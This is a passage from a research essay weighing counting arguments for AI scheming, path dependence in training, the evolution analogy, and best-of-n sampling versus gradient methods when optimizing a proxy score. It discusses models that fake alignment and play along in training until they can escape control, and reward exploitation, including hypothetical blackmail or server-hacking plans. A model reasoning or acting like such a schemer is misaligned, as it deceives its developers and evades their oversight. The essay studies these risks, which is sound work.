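Suppose every program in the imaginary programming language described earlier is 1,000 bits long. If a line takes 50 bits, the computer ignores the other 950, so 2^950 programs compute the line. If memorizing the points takes 700 bits, at most 2^300 programs begin with any one memorizing code. Even if there were 2^100 such codes, the line would still have 2^550 times as many programs. When programs are counted this way, the argument predicts generalization because of simplicity bias.

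Hubinger says that his own counting arguments were always about implementations. Critics pointed to his earlier talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), which counts essentially one model that has the developers' exact goal built in, several that contain a pointer to what the developers want, and a huge number that pursue something else and play along. But even the "one" model corresponds to an enormous number of weight settings. Hubinger accepts that the network's weights are the right space to count over, but thinks nobody understands that space well enough to do the count. One of the essay's authors replied that if the distribution of starting weights supplies the probabilities, the result is no longer a counting argument, because it doesn't appeal to indifference.

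The name matters less than what the weighted version requires. In his talk, Hubinger assumes that every sufficiently capable model has the same knowledge of the world and the same planning machinery, so that only the goals differ in complexity. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, k the number of extra bits that scheming requires, and q the share of the prior over goals that would motivate scheming. If the intended goal is the only alternative, the odds of a schemer are about

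q × 2^(g − k).

Needing a suitable goal barely lowers the schemer's odds, because nearly any long-term goal will do and q is already a sum over all of them. With q = 0.1, g = 50 and k = 20, the odds are about 100 million to one in favour of a schemer. If the values of g and k are swapped, the odds are about ten billion to one against. The result therefore depends almost entirely on g − k, rather than on the huge number of possible goals, and nobody has measured either g or k.

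Hubinger thinks k is close to zero because a capable model can already plan. A schemer works out that it should play along each time it runs, which takes computing time but few extra weights. A preference for fast computation would count against schemers, but he doubts that this preference is strong, because networks that are only just large enough to fit their data tend to generalize worst. Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning could also make the algorithm in the weights more complex, which would raise k. And g may be small if the network already represents what its developers want and needs only a pointer to it, although Hubinger argues that getting the pointer exactly right is hard.

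Belrose and Pope question whether a trained network has a separate place for its goal. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, and argue that machinery able to serve any goal takes a lot of resources to learn and maintain. The formula assumes that one can swap the goal and keep everything else fixed, which isn't possible without such machinery. They also object that description length depends on the choice of language, and Carlsmith finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means. Belrose and Pope also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with the input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it can escape.

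### What random sampling could show about schemers

In random sampling experiments, guess and check does much better than chance on the image tasks described earlier, so neither it nor SGD chooses evenly among functions. The overfitting example therefore refutes the assumption that all functions are equally likely, but it doesn't show that SGD differs from random search.

The experiments can't show how common schemers are among random networks that do well in training. If a schemer gave every test image the same label as an honest model, the comparison by Mingard and colleagues would count the two as one function. Telling them apart would require defining "function" to include the model's behaviour in situations where it could gain power. The sampled networks would also need to be capable of planning and of understanding their training, but the largest networks in those experiments had only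 a few million weights.

Even if someone measured the share of schemers in the posterior, the bounded-ratio test would give a conclusion only if that share were extreme. With C = 1000, SGD would almost never produce a schemer if schemers made up one part in a million. If non-schemers were that rare, SGD would almost always produce a schemer, and a version of the strict counting argument would succeed. The test would be inconclusive if schemers made up 10% or 90% of the posterior. C also has no known upper limit.

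### Path dependence

Weighing finished models by a prior makes sense only if the path of training has little effect on the final model. Hubinger's talk distinguishes low path dependence, where similar training runs all reach essentially the same simple solution, from high path dependence, where they can reach very different ones. When path dependence is high, predicting the result requires knowing what the model learns first.

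His evidence for high path dependence includes repeated fine-tunings of the language model BERT that did equally well on their training task but generalized very differently. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites related work that traced such variation to the starting weights and the order of the data. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which networks eventually learn an exact algorithm for arithmetic, and the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

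But agreement with random sampling is different from consistency between runs. If the posterior gives functions A and B half the probability each, a learner that samples from it perfectly will return A on some runs and B on others. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the same maximum-margin classifier from every starting point, so it is consistent between runs but matches the posterior very badly. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists several such properties that could vary separately. Arguments from priors depend on one of them, an inductive bias with a closed form, which means that one can tell which of two trained networks is more likely by inspecting them, without knowing the order in which they learned things.

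Hubinger also gives an argument for scheming that relies on the route training takes. In this argument, a model first learns rough proxies for its task. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand edge, the model may learn to go right. It also learns about the world and eventually about its own training. Hubinger assumes that developers keep adding examples that expose bad proxies, so the model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. Gradient descent could then correct the proxies one by one, or build a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want. Both take many steps with diminishing returns.

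Gradient descent could instead keep the proxies and turn them into long-term goals. A model that has such goals and understands its training will work out for itself that it should do what training rewards. Hubinger expects gradient descent to do this because one simple change brings a large improvement.

Carlsmith objects that gradient descent can't jump to a better model just because it is nearby, since every tiny change along the way has to raise the reward. Suppose a number w between 0 and 1 measures how much weight the model gives to later episodes, and the model starts doing what training rewards only when w passes 0.5. Below that point the reward doesn't depend on w, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and SGD gets no signal to increase it. Random search could draw w = 0.8 directly. Although Hubinger's argument is about gradient descent, the step from a better model being nearby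 to training finding it works only if training can try the whole change at once. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a gradual route, since a model might do what training rewards in more and more situations as w rises.

### What repeated training runs show

Since that debate began, researchers have compared many language models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs generally followed a very similar course, apart from some outliers.

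Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token, a word or piece of a word. The models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. The smaller models never converged again. The larger ones did so slowly, though faster as model size increased. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

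The models still differ in what they can do and how they write. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights predicted text about equally well across seeds, but their accuracy on benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' outputs could be told apart when only the starting weights or only the data order differed. It also suggests that such models become more alike with enough training on the same data.

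The largest differences appeared on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared models trained with three data orders and five sets of starting weights. Neither factor affected accuracy on data like the training set, but on data of a different kind, accuracy commonly shifted by at least 10%, and in the most extreme case by more than 90%. Data order and starting weights had effects of about the same size.

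So training runs can agree on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones, where scheming would become visible. This counts against the strong version of low path dependence, in which every run ends at the same solution. It doesn't show that SGD departs from the posterior, because random draws that agree on familiar inputs could also differ elsewhere. Testing that would require comparing how often each kind of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs appears under SGD and under random search.

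Consistency between seeds is also weak evidence about the effects of deliberate changes to training. Suppose all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same solution. Reaching the exception takes only about 50 bits of selection, and a brief change to the loss early in training might easily supply that much. If training is highly path dependent, checks and corrections midway through would be more useful, because a property found at that stage would probably last. But two laboratories using slightly different procedures might get models with different goals.

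### The analogy with natural selection

Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it produced people who want other things and use contraception. Many writers on AI risk conclude that SGD could similarly select for good performance and produce a model that wants something else. The analogy uses evolution, which searches by random mutation and selection, as a guide to SGD.

Carlsmith uses evolution to ask what continued selection would do to a mind that already understands its situation. He supposes that human technology stopped advancing while natural selection continued for far longer. The survivors might value the spread of their genes for its own sake, or something closely tied to it, such as having many children. Or they might spread their genes to gain power for other long-term goals, as a schemer would.

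He draws no firm prediction from this, because the two processes differ in many ways:

- Evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. SGD adjusts the network itself.
- Culture influences which human values spread.
- For most of their history, humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make it their goal. An advanced model may well have a concept of what its developers want.
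- Nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to a model's chance to escape its developers' control.

The equivalence theorems of Whitelam and colleagues and of Feldman, described earlier, don't remove these differences, and neither shows that evolution and gradient descent produce the same goals. The two also receive very different amounts of information, because selection acts on how many offspring an organism leaves, while a gradient gives a separate correction for every weight.

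That extra information helps SGD match the behaviour that training rewards, but it doesn't determine what a model does in situations that training left out. Belrose and Pope argue that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet. One reader objected that human behaviour no longer serves genetic fitness even in ordinary life, citing birth rates that had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. But modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved.

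Gradient-trained agents can fail in the same way, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This supports the claim that training can give an agent the wrong goal, but it also shows that slightly more varied training can correct this, at least in an agent too simple to understand its training and pretend to have the intended goal.

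### The best of n samples

In 2019 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether random sampling is a good model of gradient descent when the measured score is only a proxy for what people want. He often pictured optimization as drawing many points and keeping the one with the highest score, with "n bits of optimization" meaning 2^n draws, but he suspected this picture was a poor one.

For random sampling, one can calculate exactly how strong the selection is. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let x be an output's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws ranks below x only if all n do, which has probability x^n, so its density is nx^(n−1). The KL divergence from a single draw is the average logarithm of that density:

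KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log x] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that log x averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is 5.2 bits. This is a little less than the 6.6 bits that Garrabrant's shorthand gives. The divergence is smaller if outputs can tie.

The divergence grows very slowly with n. A million draws give about 12.8 nats, and reaching 100 nats would take around 7 × 10^43 draws. Gradient-based training can push a proxy much further. To separate the effect of this extra power from the effect of how the methods search, Garrabrant proposed taking points from each method with the same high proxy score and comparing their true scores.

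In a simple case, random search and gradient ascent do equally well on the true score. Let a and b be independent standard normal numbers, with a as the true score and a + 3b as the proxy. Among random points with a proxy score of 20, the true score averages 2. Gradient ascent from random starting points moves in the direction (1, 3), and when it reaches a proxy score of 20, the true score also averages 2. The full distributions match too, for the same reason that gradient descent samples the posterior in linear regression. The methods differ only in how much compute they need, since random search takes about eight billion draws to reach a proxy score that high.

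When the proxy has separate peaks, the chance of ending up on a given peak depends on its volume for random search and on its basin of attraction for gradient ascent. Suppose 1% of all possible rocket designs are sound and score high on the proxy, and another 0.01% score high only by fooling it. Random search for a high-scoring design then returns a fooling one about 1% of the time. If gradient ascent leads to a fooling design from 40% of starting points, it returns one 40% of the time. But if fooling designs are fragile and their basins cover less than 1% of starting points, gradient ascent finds them less often than random search does.

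### Testing the two methods at equal proxy score

Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the comparison on small neural networks. The true score came from a network with three hidden layers of ten tanh units, trained on 1,023 random points. They trained it because networks with random weights were so smooth that a proxy could copy them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same shape, trained to match the true score at 50 points. They drew a million random inputs, improved each with 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and compared improved with unimproved inputs within narrow bands of proxy score. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

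At equal proxy score, the gradient-optimized inputs had fairly consistently worse true scores than the random ones. But when the proxy was trained to match the gradient of the true score at the sampled points instead of its value, the gradient-optimized inputs did significantly better.

The reversal makes sense because gradient steps follow the proxy's slope, which can point the wrong way even when the proxy's value is nearly right everywhere. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) to the true score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Random sampling uses only the values, so these slope errors don't misdirect it.

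As a check, they also compared random inputs with the best of 100. At equal proxy scores, the two groups had the same true scores, as expected, because choosing by proxy score can't favour one of two inputs whose proxy scores are equal. Taking the best of n therefore raises the proxy score without changing the true scores to expect at a given proxy score, whereas gradient descent can change both.

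The experiment optimized the inputs of tiny networks, while training optimizes weights. It shows that the difference can be in either direction, but not which direction to expect for a real model and proxy.

### From reward models to current methods

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known comparison with language models. They used one large reward model as the true score and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by taking the best of n or by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score roughly followed

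best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Under both formulas, the true score rises at first and then falls as optimization continues.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so at equal divergence it could look less harmful only because it had achieved less. Reinforcement learning can move a model far from its starting point in directions that affect neither score, while best-of-n sampling changes the distribution only according to the proxy. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing them, and Garrabrant's comparison at equal proxy score is fairer.

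Best-of-n sampling can also pick bad answers with high proxy scores when n is large, as Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher proxy score than every good answer. Best-of-n then picks one of these answers 1% of the time when n is 10 and 63% of the time when n is 1,000.

The same year, Qiu and colleagues ran the test described earlier, which rewarded short answers and was close to Garrabrant's comparison. At similar rewards, the gradient-based method GRPO sometimes exploited the reward, while the evolution strategy (ES) did not. This agrees with Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's first result, but ES isn't best-of-n sampling, because it averages over perturbations and takes many steps.

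Gan and Isola (2026) searched randomly around pretrained weights, which is much closer to best-of-n. But they scored each model on whether it solved the tasks, so they didn't test what happens when the score is a misleading proxy.

Arguments against AI risk can also rely on random search. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that asks a language model for N treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that a very large N would produce plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, not plans to hack the server or blackmail the management. For example, a plan might have staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They acknowledge that a real system that searches internally would probably not use a single round of random sampling.

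If the language model would propose a workable blackmail plan once in 10^30 attempts, sampling won't find one at any feasible N. But a system that improved its plans step by step could reach a plan that it would almost never propose outright. Whether it did so would depend on the classifier, which might give a better score to endless cleaning at every step.
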